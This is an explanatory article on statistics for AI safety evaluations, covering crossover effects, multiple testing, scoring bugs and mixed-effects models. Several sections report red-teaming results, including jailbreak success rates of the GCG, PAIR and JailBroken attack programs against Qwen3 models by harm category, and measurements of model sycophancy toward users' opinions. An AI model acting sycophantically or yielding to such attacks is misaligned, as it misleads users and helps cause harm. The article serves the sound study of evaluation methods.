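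Even for Qwen3-32B, the size of the reversal may depend on whether the model's reasoning mode is on. The figures in the table come from tests with it off. In another set of published figures, which seems to come from tests with it on, the five languages average only about one point below English, and Chinese and Thai are above it.

### Prompt language and response language

In most multilingual tests, models reply in the language of the prompt, so testers can't tell whether the prompt's language or the answer's language matters. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, varied the two separately, using English and Norwegian. They measured the length of answers, not their safety, but their results are a simple example of a crossover interaction.

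Five models answered 68 ordinary questions about ethics, culture, health and social life in all four combinations of languages. The average answer had this many words:

| | English answer | Norwegian answer | Effect of answering in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 | +224.0 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 | −76.4 |
| Mean | 348.0 | 274.2 | +73.8 |

Answers in English were 224 words longer than answers in Norwegian when the prompt was in English, but 76 words shorter when the prompt was in Norwegian, an interaction of about 300 words. The main effect, averaged over both prompt languages, is +74 words, which has the wrong sign for Norwegian prompts.

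Switching the prompt from Norwegian to English made English answers 160 words longer and Norwegian answers 141 words shorter, so the average effect of prompt language was an increase of only 9 words.

The cause of the interaction is unclear. When the two languages differed, the prompt included an explicit instruction to answer in the other language, and the two conditions with that instruction had the shortest answers. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the design can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of mixing languages.

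A limit on output length also cut off some answers, mostly Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts. Those answers would have been even longer without the limit, so it probably made the reversal look smaller than it was.

### Safety training that helps on one test and hurts on another

Safety training can make a model safer on one test and less safe on another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training. They ran three published attack programs (GCG, PAIR and JailBroken) on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each program had up to ten attempts per request, and the researchers repeated every test ten times.

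| Requests with a harmful response within ten attempts | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | +31 pp |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | −23 pp |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | −3 pp |
| Mean | 73.3% | 75.0% | +1.7 pp |

The extra training made the model much easier to break with one program and much harder to break with another. The 95% confidence intervals for the GCG and PAIR results extend at most two points on either side, so chance is not a plausible explanation for those two changes. Averaging the results for the three programs would suggest that the training had almost no effect. Ehghaghi and colleagues do not report this average, but a headline score could easily be built that way.

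Counting attempts ignores how much computing each attack needs, so Ehghaghi and colleagues also estimated the number of calculations per attack and how much an attacker's success rate rose for a given amount of computing. This rise was smaller, and therefore safer, for SafeRL than for the base model under PAIR (7.6 versus 16.6) and JailBroken (16.0 versus 22.1), but larger under GCG (2.1 versus 0.9).

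The JailBroken improvement is an average over six categories of harm, but not all of them improved. For cybercrime and for illegal activities, SafeRL was easier to exploit per unit of computing than the model without the extra training. The same was true of a third category, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. The main text lists chemical and biological weapons and drugs, while a chart caption lists misinformation. The 200 requests average only about 33 per category, so these results are less certain than the overall ones.

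SafeRL also protected against some harms much more than others. Attacks needed about five times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. A company worried mainly about cybercrime would learn little from the overall improvement.

Under PAIR, the base model resisted better when the attacker's budget was low, but SafeRL resisted better at higher budgets. A tester who stopped early would therefore have rated the base model as more resistant.

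Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training covered some kinds of attack and some categories of harm better than others. That would fit the results, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

Averaging would be less misleading for the results on another model family, Tulu 3. Its developers published versions from several stages of training. Between the first stage after basic training and the last, the success rate rose from 31% to 54% under GCG, from 42% to 79% under PAIR and from 50% to 90% under JailBroken. A mean over the three programs would also rise, matching the direction of each.

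### Reasoning mode

Some models have an optional reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Comparing results with the mode on and off is a good experiment because the model's weights stay the same. The extra steps could help a model identify a harmful request, but they could also help it work out how to fulfil one.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found an effect in one direction. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 on harmful requests, and turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate of the final answers at every size:

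| Unsafe final answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 pp |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 pp |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 pp |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 pp |

The increase for the largest model narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0535). When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful material in the reasoning itself, the increases ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 points and were significant at all four sizes. Some rise on that measure is expected because reasoning mode adds more text that can be unsafe. The effects on final answers vary in size but all run in the same direction, so their mean of about +4.8 points is a reasonable summary of these four models.

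*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also reports increases for Qwen3, using 2,000 other harmful prompts and a different judge. The largest model had the biggest increase in that paper, but the two largest models have the smallest increases in the table.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found a reversal within one model family. They gave Qwen3 models 1,128 harmful requests and rated how dangerous and how practical the answers were. Reasoning made answers riskier in the 0.6B model, safer in mid-sized models, and riskier in the 235B model. They present this comparison as a chart, so the directions of the effects are clearer than their exact sizes.

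If the mid-sized group includes the 4B and 8B models, this conflicts with the results of Latif and colleagues. The two teams used different prompts and judges, and one rated answers on a scale from 0 to 3 while the other marked them safe or unsafe. Latif and colleagues also ran their 4B and 8B models in compressed 4-bit form. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, so it is too early to conclude that reasoning helps models of one size and hurts those of another.

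The kind of test can also reverse the effect of slow thinking on safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers ten models that can use either fast or slow thinking. On plain harmful requests from four benchmarks, slow thinking tended to be less safe. Under one kind of adversarial test, it consistently made most models safer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced harmful responses to 35.2% of the requests in one benchmark with fast thinking and to none with slow thinking.

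Zhang and colleagues also found that Grok's reasoning versions had a lower unsafe rate than its non-reasoning versions, by 25.4 points in English and 12.0 points in Bengali. This is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, because xAI offers the versions as separate models, which may differ in other ways.

A change of sign can also come from the measurement. In another experiment, Latif and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a copy given extra safety training by a standard method. They ran both through the same test twice, with matching recorded settings and each model always choosing its most likely next word. The trained copy's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original's in one run and 5.5 points lower in the other. With eight responses per prompt, the difference was −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to +1.6).

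## How to tell a real reversal from noise or a measurement error

Any large table of results is likely to show some reversals by chance. Suppose a new test condition has no effect on any of six models. Random variation still moves each score up or down a little, and all six move in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). The other 97% of the time, some models appear to get safer and others less safe.

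Mixed signs are also likely when a condition harms every model slightly and equally. If it lowers each model's measured safety by 1 percentage point, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 3 points, at least one of the six models has about a 94% chance of appearing to improve. Standard errors of that size are normal with 500 items per condition.

Researchers can also see an interaction where they have no good evidence for one. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives two likely reasons why so many published interaction studies seemed to find one. Some researchers try one subgroup after another until a result is statistically significant. Others conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't.

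*Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes*, a textbook chapter on clinical trials, gives an example of the second mistake. In a trial of vitamin D for pregnant women, the supplement raised calcium levels in 454 bottle-fed babies (p = 0.0002) but had no significant effect in 166 breast-fed babies (p = 0.44). The difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.22), so the trial gave no good evidence that the supplement's effect depended on how the babies were fed. A safeguard that significantly helps one model and has no significant effect on another may likewise help both equally. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* recommends a confidence interval for the effect in each subgroup and a direct test of the interaction.

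### How much data an interaction needs

Testing the interaction directly takes more data than testing the pooled effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the difference for two equal groups. Suppose a tester divides N responses equally between two models and two conditions, and individual responses have a standard deviation of σ. The pooled effect compares two averages of N/2 responses each:

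standard error of pooled effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the difference between the two models' effects, so it combines four averages of N/4 responses each:

standard error of interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the pooled effect's. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, estimating an interaction as large as the pooled effect with the same relative precision takes four times as much data. An interaction half as large takes sixteen times as much.

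Small studies of interactions produce misleading results even when those results are statistically significant. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting the pooled effect, it has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Gelman calculates that the interaction estimates that reach significance in such a study are, on average, more than three times too large.

The factor of sixteen doesn't apply to reversals, because the interaction is always more than twice as large as the pooled effect, which makes up for its larger standard error. If one effect is +a and the other is −b, the interaction is a + b, while the pooled effect is half the difference between a and b. With effects of +15 and −15 points, the pooled effect is zero however much data is collected, but a modest sample would be enough to detect the interaction.

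To claim a reversal, a tester also needs evidence that each effect has the sign it seems to have. With 500 items per condition and safety rates near 50%, one model's effect has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 9 points. To have the same chance of detecting each of two effects, +5 and −5 points, the tester would need nearly 1,600 items per condition for each model. Measured rates vary less near 0% or 100%, so a tester can detect smaller effects there with the same number of items. Gringras calculated that 500 items were enough to detect a drop of about 5.8 points from 90%.

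### Gail and Simon's test for a crossover

An ordinary interaction test can show that effects differ between models, but not that they point in opposite directions. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for such reversals in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that the true effects are either all zero or above, or all zero or below.

To run the test, an analyst divides each group's effect by its standard error and squares the result. The analyst then sums the squares separately for positive and negative effects. The test statistic, T, is the smaller of the two sums. If no crossover exists, one of the sums contains only noise and should be small.

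The documentation for the statistical software SAS, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, gives the p-value for k groups:

p = Σ P(χ²ₕ > T) × B(h; k − 1, ½), for h from 1 to k − 1

Here χ²ₕ is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom, and B is the binomial probability of h heads in k − 1 coin tosses. The formula covers the case where a false alarm is most likely, when one group has a large effect and the others have none. The measured effect in each of the other groups then has the opposite sign from the large effect half the time. With five groups, T must exceed about 6.50 for a p-value below 0.05.

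The two kinds of test can give different answers. *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes* applies both to a breast cancer trial that compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus the drug tamoxifen. In three of four subgroups, the share of patients alive and free of disease after three years was 4.7 to 15.1 percentage points higher with tamoxifen. In the fourth, it was 16.3 points lower. The ordinary interaction test gave p = 0.0096, but Gail and Simon's test gave p = 0.088. The trial therefore provided good evidence that the benefit of tamoxifen varied between subgroups, but only weak evidence that it was harmful in any of them.

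The same test applies to the five models that Gringras evaluated for sycophancy with and without the map-reduce scaffold. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion. The standard errors assume 500 separate items per cell, or slightly fewer for GPT-5.2.

| | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Change | Standard error | (Change / standard error)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp | 2.5 | 57.5 |
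| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp | 3.1 | 30.1 |

The positive changes add up to about 59 and the negative ones to about 32. The smaller sum is far above 6.50, and its p-value is about 3 in 10 million. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Llama 4 and Opus, and none of the other three changes is distinguishable from zero.

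This calculation is approximate because it ignores the pairing of items. Each model answered the same questions in both conditions, so a question's difficulty largely cancels out of the change. If d is the share of items whose score changes and Δ is the net change, the paired standard error is

√((d − Δ²)/n)

Across the five models, about 27% of the scores changed, which implies a typical standard error of about 2.3 points instead of 2.9. Gringras also found that ignoring the pairing widened the confidence intervals. The table therefore understates the evidence on average.

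The models were also tested on shared questions, while Gail and Simon's test assumes separate groups. A simpler check is whether each model's 95% confidence interval excludes zero, since each interval is valid whether or not the two models' errors are related. The intervals are −22.8 to −10.8 points for Opus and +13.9 to +23.7 for Llama 4, both far from zero.

A nonsignificant result from the test would not have shown that all the effects pointed the same way. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the common tests for crossovers as biased and not very powerful.

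### Why the most extreme result is usually exaggerated

Opus and Llama 4 stand out partly because they are the two extremes in a large set of results. Gringras has valid data for 23 combinations of model and benchmark, each with three scaffolds, which makes 69 effects. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, about three or four would be false positives at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%.

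The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple testing by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/69, or about 0.0007. The less strict Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/69, the next smallest with 0.05/68 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The p-values for the changes in Opus and Llama 4 are well below even the Bonferroni threshold.

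This kind of correction limits false alarms but does not reduce exaggeration. Every estimate is a true value plus some random error, so the highest estimate in a table probably reflects both a high true value and an error that pushed it up. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse, the exaggeration of the top score, on 14 public leaderboards that rank models by capability rather than safety. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on it, and checked how far the winner's score exceeded that model's score on all the tasks. They then scaled down the average excess because the samples were smaller than the full benchmark. The top score was exaggerated by an estimated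 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest value on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top two scores, both 79.2%, were about 0.9 points too high. The leaderboard's record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring those winners again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It would take about four times as many tasks to halve the exaggeration in the winner's score without it.

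The problem can be worse for changes than for scores, because a change contains the random errors of two scores and a reversal involves selecting both the highest and lowest changes. If all five models in the sycophancy test had the same true effect, noise alone would put the highest and lowest estimates about 7 points apart on average, but the actual gap was 35.6 points. Noise accounts for only about 5% of the variance among the five changes, so selection probably exaggerates the gap by a point or two. Mixed-effects models correct for this kind of exaggeration by shrinking extreme estimates toward the average.

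Noise can produce small reversals much more easily than large ones. If a table with 500 items per cell showed +4 points for one model and −3 for another, the results would still be consistent with the same true effect in all five models.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

A real change can have an uninteresting cause. Llama 4 started at 11.0%, so its score could fall by at most 11 points but rise by 89. A model that starts at 95% can rise by only 5. If a condition simply disrupts the models, low scores will tend to rise and high scores to fall.

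If a condition makes a model answer a share r of two-option questions at random, a score that started at p will change by r × (50% − p). If map-reduce had made about 48% of Llama 4's answers random, the model's score would have risen from 11.0% to 29.8% without the model getting any better at resisting pressure.

Random answering can't explain the fall in Opus's score. Opus started at 49.0%, and random answers would have kept it close to 50% on questions with two options and raised it on questions with more. There is also some evidence against random answering for Llama 4, which resisted the user's opinion on 35.8% of items when its sub-questions left out the user's politics, values and opinions, but on only 12.4% when they included them. Purely random answers would not depend on the sub-questions, although the two groups contained different items, which could also have affected the rates.

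A very low score is often partly bad luck, so a second measurement tends to be higher even if nothing has changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain only a small part of Llama 4's rise, because the standard error of its starting score was about 1.4 points.

Gringras reports a correlation of −0.41 between the starting score and the change under map-reduce, across the 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Higher scores tended to fall more. That could mean that the scaffold makes models reconsider answers that were already good, but the correlation is weak evidence for this. The change is the new score minus the starting score, so the starting score appears in both quantities. If starting and new scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of r with each other, the correlation between starting score and change must be

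−√((1 − r)/2)

This gives −0.41 when r is 0.66. Two sets of scores that agree fairly well but imperfectly will therefore produce roughly this result whatever the cause. (Gringras used ranks, so the formula is only a guide.)

The 23 points are not independent either, because they come from six models and four benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered average scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, which had the highest starting averages, and raised them on the other two benchmarks. Differences between the four benchmarks could therefore produce most of the pattern. With a p-value of 0.0495, the result would barely be significant even if all 23 points were independent. Gringras acknowledges that the study can't identify a mechanism.

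White and Elbourne's point about effect measures also applies to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which statisticians often use for rates because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A fall from 90% to 75% is 10 points smaller than a fall from 50% to 25%, but both cut the odds of a safe response to a third, the first from 9 to 3 and the second from 1 to 1/3. The interaction therefore disappears on the log-odds scale.

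The sycophancy crossover keeps its signs, with changes of −0.70 for Opus and +1.23 for Llama 4.

When effects run in opposite directions, two analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the average effect from the same responses if one measures change in percentage points and the other in log-odds. For example, if one model falls from 50% to 30% and another rises from 5% to 20%, the average change is −2.5 percentage points but +0.36 in log-odds.

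### Scoring errors that look like reversals

None of these statistical checks can detect a mistake in the scoring. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's ReAct effect was −1.6 or +0.6 percentage points, depending on how unreadable answers were counted. The effect could be anywhere from −2.7 to +1.7 points, depending on how many of the unreadable answers in each condition were safe, so we can't tell from the data whether it is positive or negative.

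Many of those unreadable answers probably had little to do with Gemini's behaviour. Gringras reached the model through three services. The scoring program failed to read 3.0% of multiple-choice answers from OpenRouter, where answers were limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), and 0.6% from each of the other two. On BBQ with ReAct, 38 of 335 OpenRouter records ended with a response of at least 1,000 tokens, so the limit may have cut off some of these responses before the final answer.

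Unreadable answers also matter for the sycophancy reversal. With map-reduce, the program couldn't read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers (about 120 of 2,117), compared with 0.3% without a scaffold. The published table combines three benchmarks. If the failures were spread evenly across them, dropping the unreadable answers would shrink Opus's fall in sycophancy resistance from 16.8 to about 15 points, and the smaller sum in Gail and Simon's test would still be about 25.

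If all 120 unreadable answers were to sycophancy items, dropping them would leave a fall of only about 6.5 points and a sum of about 6, close to the critical value. Counting them all as non-sycophantic would turn the fall into a rise. It is unlikely that all of them were to sycophancy items, but a disproportionate share plausibly were, since a model might decline to pick a side on a political question. A count of unreadable answers for each benchmark would show how many were.

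A scoring bug can create a much larger false difference. In a side experiment, Gringras compared two commercial agent frameworks, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, on factual questions about AI. When the scoring program found no clearly marked answer, it looked for any capital letter standing alone. Responses from the OpenAI framework were often long and began with phrases like "I can determine that", so the program recorded the answer as "I". CrewAI's responses were usually a single letter, which the program read correctly. The frameworks appeared 48 points apart, and fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15.

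Gringras found the bug by reading the responses. Rerunning the analysis with different statistical choices did not reveal it. Gringras found a second bug the same way. In these framework tests, the software had left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like a dramatic increase in bias.

Some scoring rules affect only one model, so their effects are especially easy to mistake for an interaction. Llama 4 often reasons at length before answering, so Gringras's main program reads the last answer in each response instead of the first. This raised Llama 4's measured accuracy in one BBQ test from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models. If the program had read the first answer, any condition that encouraged longer reasoning could have seemed to harm only Llama 4.

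Judge models can introduce the same kind of error. If a judge prefers long answers, and a new condition lengthens one model's answers and shortens another's, the judge's scores for the two models will move in opposite directions even if quality stays the same. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that a judge with "substantial agreement" with human raters can still produce a highly significant false finding. Arawjo recommends having people score a small random sample of the responses, then using their scores to estimate the judge's bias and correct the results and their confidence intervals.

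### The order of the checks

The check for scoring errors comes first, because more data makes a result caused by a bug look more certain. Collecting new data comes last because it costs the most.

1. Read raw prompts and responses from both conditions for each model in the supposed reversal, including responses that the program scored without difficulty.
2. Count the unreadable answers separately for each model, condition and benchmark. Calculate the effects with those answers counted as unsafe, with them left out, and with the most extreme assumptions in each direction. If a judge model did the scoring, compare it with human scores in both conditions.
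3. Calculate each model's effect from paired items, with a confidence interval. Test the interaction, and then use Gail and Simon's test to see whether the effects really have opposite signs.
4. Correct for every comparison that anyone examined, including those that never reached the final table.
5. Check whether random answering or a floor or ceiling could produce the same pattern. Before claiming that one effect is larger than another, repeat the comparison in log-odds.
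6. Test the most extreme models again on new items, and use the new results to estimate the size of the reversal. The original estimates helped to select those models, so they are probably too large.

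## How mixed-effects models estimate variation between models

Even if further tests confirm that a scaffold makes one language model safer and another less safe, a company that uses a third model still has to guess what the scaffold will do to it. The guess depends on how much the effect varies among language models, which can be estimated with a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that estimates average effects and how they vary between groups, such as items or language models. A single term in the regression estimates the variation in the scaffold's effect, and several published analyses leave it out.

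### Building the regression

Each response is either safe or unsafe, so the usual starting point is logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a safe response:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁C

Here p is the probability of a safe response, and logit(p) is its log-odds. C is 0 in the baseline condition and 1 in the new one, so β₀ is the baseline log-odds and β₁ is the change in log-odds under the new condition. In Gringras's sycophancy test, 33.8% of responses resisted the user's opinion without a scaffold and 34.2% did with map-reduce. That gives β₀ = −0.67 and β₁ = +0.02.

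This version treats all the responses as independent, but some items are hard for every model. The next version gives each item its own level:

logit(pᵢ) = β₀ + β₁C + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The new term uᵢ is a random intercept that measures how much easier or harder item i is than the average item. It is called an intercept because it shifts the item's log-odds by the same amount in both conditions, and random because the regression assumes that these shifts follow a normal distribution across items and estimates their standard deviation, σ.

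Language models differ in level too, as Opus 4.6 (49.0%) and Llama 4 (11.0%) did without a scaffold. A second random intercept, vⱼ, gives each model j its own level:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = β₀ + β₁C + uᵢ + vⱼ

The effect of the condition is still the same β₁ for every model. A random slope, wⱼ, lets it differ:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = β₀ + (β₁ + wⱼ)C + uᵢ + vⱼ, with wⱼ ~ Normal(0, ω²)

Model j's effect is β₁ + wⱼ, where β₁ is the average effect and wⱼ is the model's departure from it. Reversals are more common when the standard deviation of these departures, ω, is large relative to the average effect. About 16% of models will move in the opposite direction if the average effect is as large as ω, and half will move each way if it is zero.

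The regression usually also estimates the correlation between vⱼ and wⱼ, since models that start low may respond differently from models that start high. In the sycophancy data, the correlation between a model's starting log-odds and its change is about −0.94. Most of that correlation comes from Opus and Llama 4, and random error in the starting scores makes it more negative.

### Why random intercepts miss a crossover

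Leaving out wⱼ makes the regression estimate a single effect for all models. In the invented example, model A's measured safety falls from 80% to 65% and model B's rises from 50% to 65%. With random intercepts only, the regression estimates a shared effect of zero. It predicts about 72.5% for A and 57.5% for B in both conditions, so all four predictions are off by about 7.5 points. Testing more items would make the predictions look more precise without correcting these errors.

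This is easy to overlook because a regression with an intercept for each model does adjust for differences between models, but only for differences in their baseline scores.

Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, used a regression of this kind. They tested 20 prompts against a plain baseline prompt on a recommendation task, where a language model ranks ten products, articles or other options for a user based on that user's past choices. Five low-cost models did the task for 1,600 users. In simplified notation, the regression was

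accuracy = β₀ + β(prompt) + γ(user) + γ(LLM) + γ(metric) + ε

where β(prompt) is a prompt's effect relative to the baseline, the three γ terms are random intercepts, and ε is the remaining error. Nothing in the formula lets a prompt's effect differ between language models.

Kusano and colleagues also analysed each model separately, and those results show a clear crossover for the ReAct prompt, which asks for a sequence of observations, thoughts and actions:

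| Model | Change in accuracy with ReAct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +12.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +5.8% |
| Phi-4 | −0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −13.8% |
| Mean | −0.3% |

The two gains and GPT-4o-mini's loss were statistically significant. Yet Kusano and colleagues conclude from the regression that ReAct and two other prompts "performed significantly better across all datasets and LLMs".

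That conclusion is odd even as a statement about the average, because ReAct and the baseline have the same mean score over the five models, 0.427, on one of the two accuracy metrics. Kusano and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models may have influenced the regression more. But all five models served the same users, and this formula would give them equal weight in balanced data, so the significant result remains unexplained.

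*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway language models that act as judges, also uses random intercepts for models and items. It reports that differences between models account for 2.6% of the variance and differences between items for 6.6%. The 2.6% measures how much the models' average levels differ, so two judges with the same average but opposite reactions to the earlier messages would add nothing to it.

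*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) used a mixed-effects model with a term that lets a factor's effect differ between language models. It tested seven open-weight models in 63 languages, on capability rather than safety. One factor was tokenizer fertility, the average number of pieces a model's software splits each word of a language into. On reasoning tests, the average effect of fertility was indistinguishable from zero. But the models' individual effects had a standard deviation of 5.8 points of accuracy for each one-standard-deviation increase in fertility, and these differences between models accounted for 12.1% of all the variance in scores.

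Fertility's effect averages near zero but varies widely between models, which implies that some models' scores rise with fertility. Uppadhyay and colleagues interpret the variation as high fertility lowering some models' scores a lot and others' barely at all. That pattern alone would make the average effect clearly negative. It isn't clear which models' scores rise, and they acknowledge that seven models are too few to estimate the individual slopes well.

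### Predicting the effect on a new model

In Gringras's sycophancy results, the five models' changes under map-reduce (+3.3, −16.8, −4.2, +1.2 and +18.8 points) have a mean of +0.46 and a standard deviation of 12.9.

Two different intervals follow from these numbers. A confidence interval for the mean gives a range for the average effect over all models like these:

0.46 ± 2.776 × 12.9/√5 = −15.5 to +16.5 pp

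A prediction interval gives a range for the effect on one new model:

0.46 ± 2.776 × 12.9 × √(1 + 1/5) = −39 to +40 pp

The multiplier 2.776 is the 95% value of the t distribution for five observations. The 1 under the second square root represents variation between individual models, and the 1/5 represents uncertainty about their mean.

Gringras also published a 90% interval for the average effect on these five models, from −1.5 to +2.1. This interval allows for uncertainty about the items but treats the models as fixed. The table gives its approximate 95% equivalent.

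| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on these five models | +0.2 pp | −1.9 to +2.4 pp |
| Average effect on all similar models | +0.5 pp | −15.5 to +16.5 pp |
| Effect on one new model | +0.5 pp | −39 to +40 pp |

The first estimate is slightly lower because it covers only items with valid records in both conditions.

According to the third row, a new model has about a 36% chance of losing at least 5 points with map-reduce and a 38% chance of gaining at least 5, so a company thinking of using map-reduce with an untested model should test that model first. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that map-reduce makes no practical difference to sycophancy.

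More items would narrow the first interval but hardly affect the other two. More models would narrow the interval for the average effect toward zero width. But if the standard deviation stayed at 12.9, the prediction interval would never get much narrower than about 50 points, because it reflects real differences between models.

Confusing the first two intervals can also produce false findings. Suppose map-reduce had no average effect over all models, but individual effects varied as much as they did here. A team that tested five models on 500 items each, and used only random intercepts, would find a significant average effect about 70% of the time, and that effect would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The finding could be correct for those five models but would not predict the average effect in another five.

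The prediction interval assumes that effects are normally distributed across models. Three of the five changes are within 5 points of zero, and the other two are more than 16 points from it on opposite sides. That doesn't look much like a normal distribution, but five values are too few to tell. If most models' scores barely change and a few change a lot, the interval is too wide for a typical model.

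Even if the distribution is normal, five models give only a rough estimate of its spread. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 8 to 37 points.

Percentage points cause another problem near the ends of the scale, where a model that starts at 33.8% can't fall by 39 points. In log-odds, the five changes have a mean of +0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a prediction interval of −2.1 to +2.3. For a model that starts at 33.8%, this interval corresponds to a map-reduce score between 6% and 83%.

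### What Gringras's main analysis leaves out

The confidence interval for the main result of *Safety Under Scaffolding* also treats the tested models as given. Across all four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1 points.

The six models' changes were −15.5, −15.1, −6.9, −6.1, +0.8 (Gemini, on only three benchmarks) and +0.9 points. The same formulas give an interval of about −15 to +1 for the average over similar models and −27 to +13 for one new model. The evidence is therefore very strong that map-reduce lowered the average score of these six models, but borderline that it would do so for models in general.

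Before collecting data, Gringras registered a mixed-effects logistic regression with a random intercept for each item. The published analysis instead uses ordinary logistic regression with separate terms for each model and benchmark, and clustered standard errors that allow responses to the same item to be related. This avoids the assumption that item difficulty is normally distributed.

The change also has drawbacks. The published regression doesn't estimate how much items vary in difficulty. It also estimates a different kind of effect, since a random-intercept regression estimates the effect on a given item, while the clustered one estimates the effect on the whole mix of items. The effect on a given item is further from zero when items vary in difficulty. With an item standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, it would be about 1.5 times as large. Gringras did not fit the registered regression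 to the final data, so readers can't compare the two regressions' results.

The registered regression had no random slope for models either, so switching methods did not remove any estimate of variation between models. Gringras tested whether scaffold effects differed between models by adding a separate term for each combination of model and scaffold, and found very strong evidence that they did (p < 10⁻⁹⁴). That test covers only the six models in the study and can't be used to predict how much scaffold effects might differ in a seventh.

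### Shrinkage

A random slope also changes the estimates for the tested models. It pulls each one toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. In the simplest case,

shrunk effect = mean + k × (measured effect − mean), with k = ω²/(ω² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the model's measured effect. If s is small compared with ω, k is close to 1 and the estimate barely moves. If the measurement is noisy, k is closer to 0 and the estimate moves most of the way to the mean.

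In the sycophancy data, the standard errors are about 3 points. Removing that noise from the observed spread leaves ω at about 12.5 points, so k is about 0.95. Opus's estimate shrinks from −16.8 to −15.9, and Llama 4's from +18.8 to +17.8. If each model had answered only 20 items per condition, with the same observed changes and the same ω, k would be about 0.42, and the estimates would be −6.7 for Opus and +8.1 for Llama 4.

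Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can understate how much an unusual model differs from the others. If Opus's true change were −16.8 points, the shrunk estimate from 20 items would hide most of the harm. A tester worried about the worst-affected model should also report its unshrunk result, or collect enough data that shrinkage makes little difference.

### Named models or models in general

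A tester also has to decide whether to treat models as fixed effects, each with its own coefficient, or as random effects, drawn from a larger population. The conclusions apply to the tested models if the effects are fixed, and can extend to similar models if they are random.

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), for example, treats models as fixed effects when it compares several named language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. The models are fixed because the goal is to compare those particular systems, while the papers are random effects because they represent papers in general.

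A regression that treats models as fixed effects can still estimate a different condition effect for each model if it includes an interaction between model and condition. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), on explanations written by language models, uses a separate condition effect for each judge model and a random intercept for each item. When a study has only a few named models, fixed effects avoid the need to estimate a distribution across models from a handful of values.

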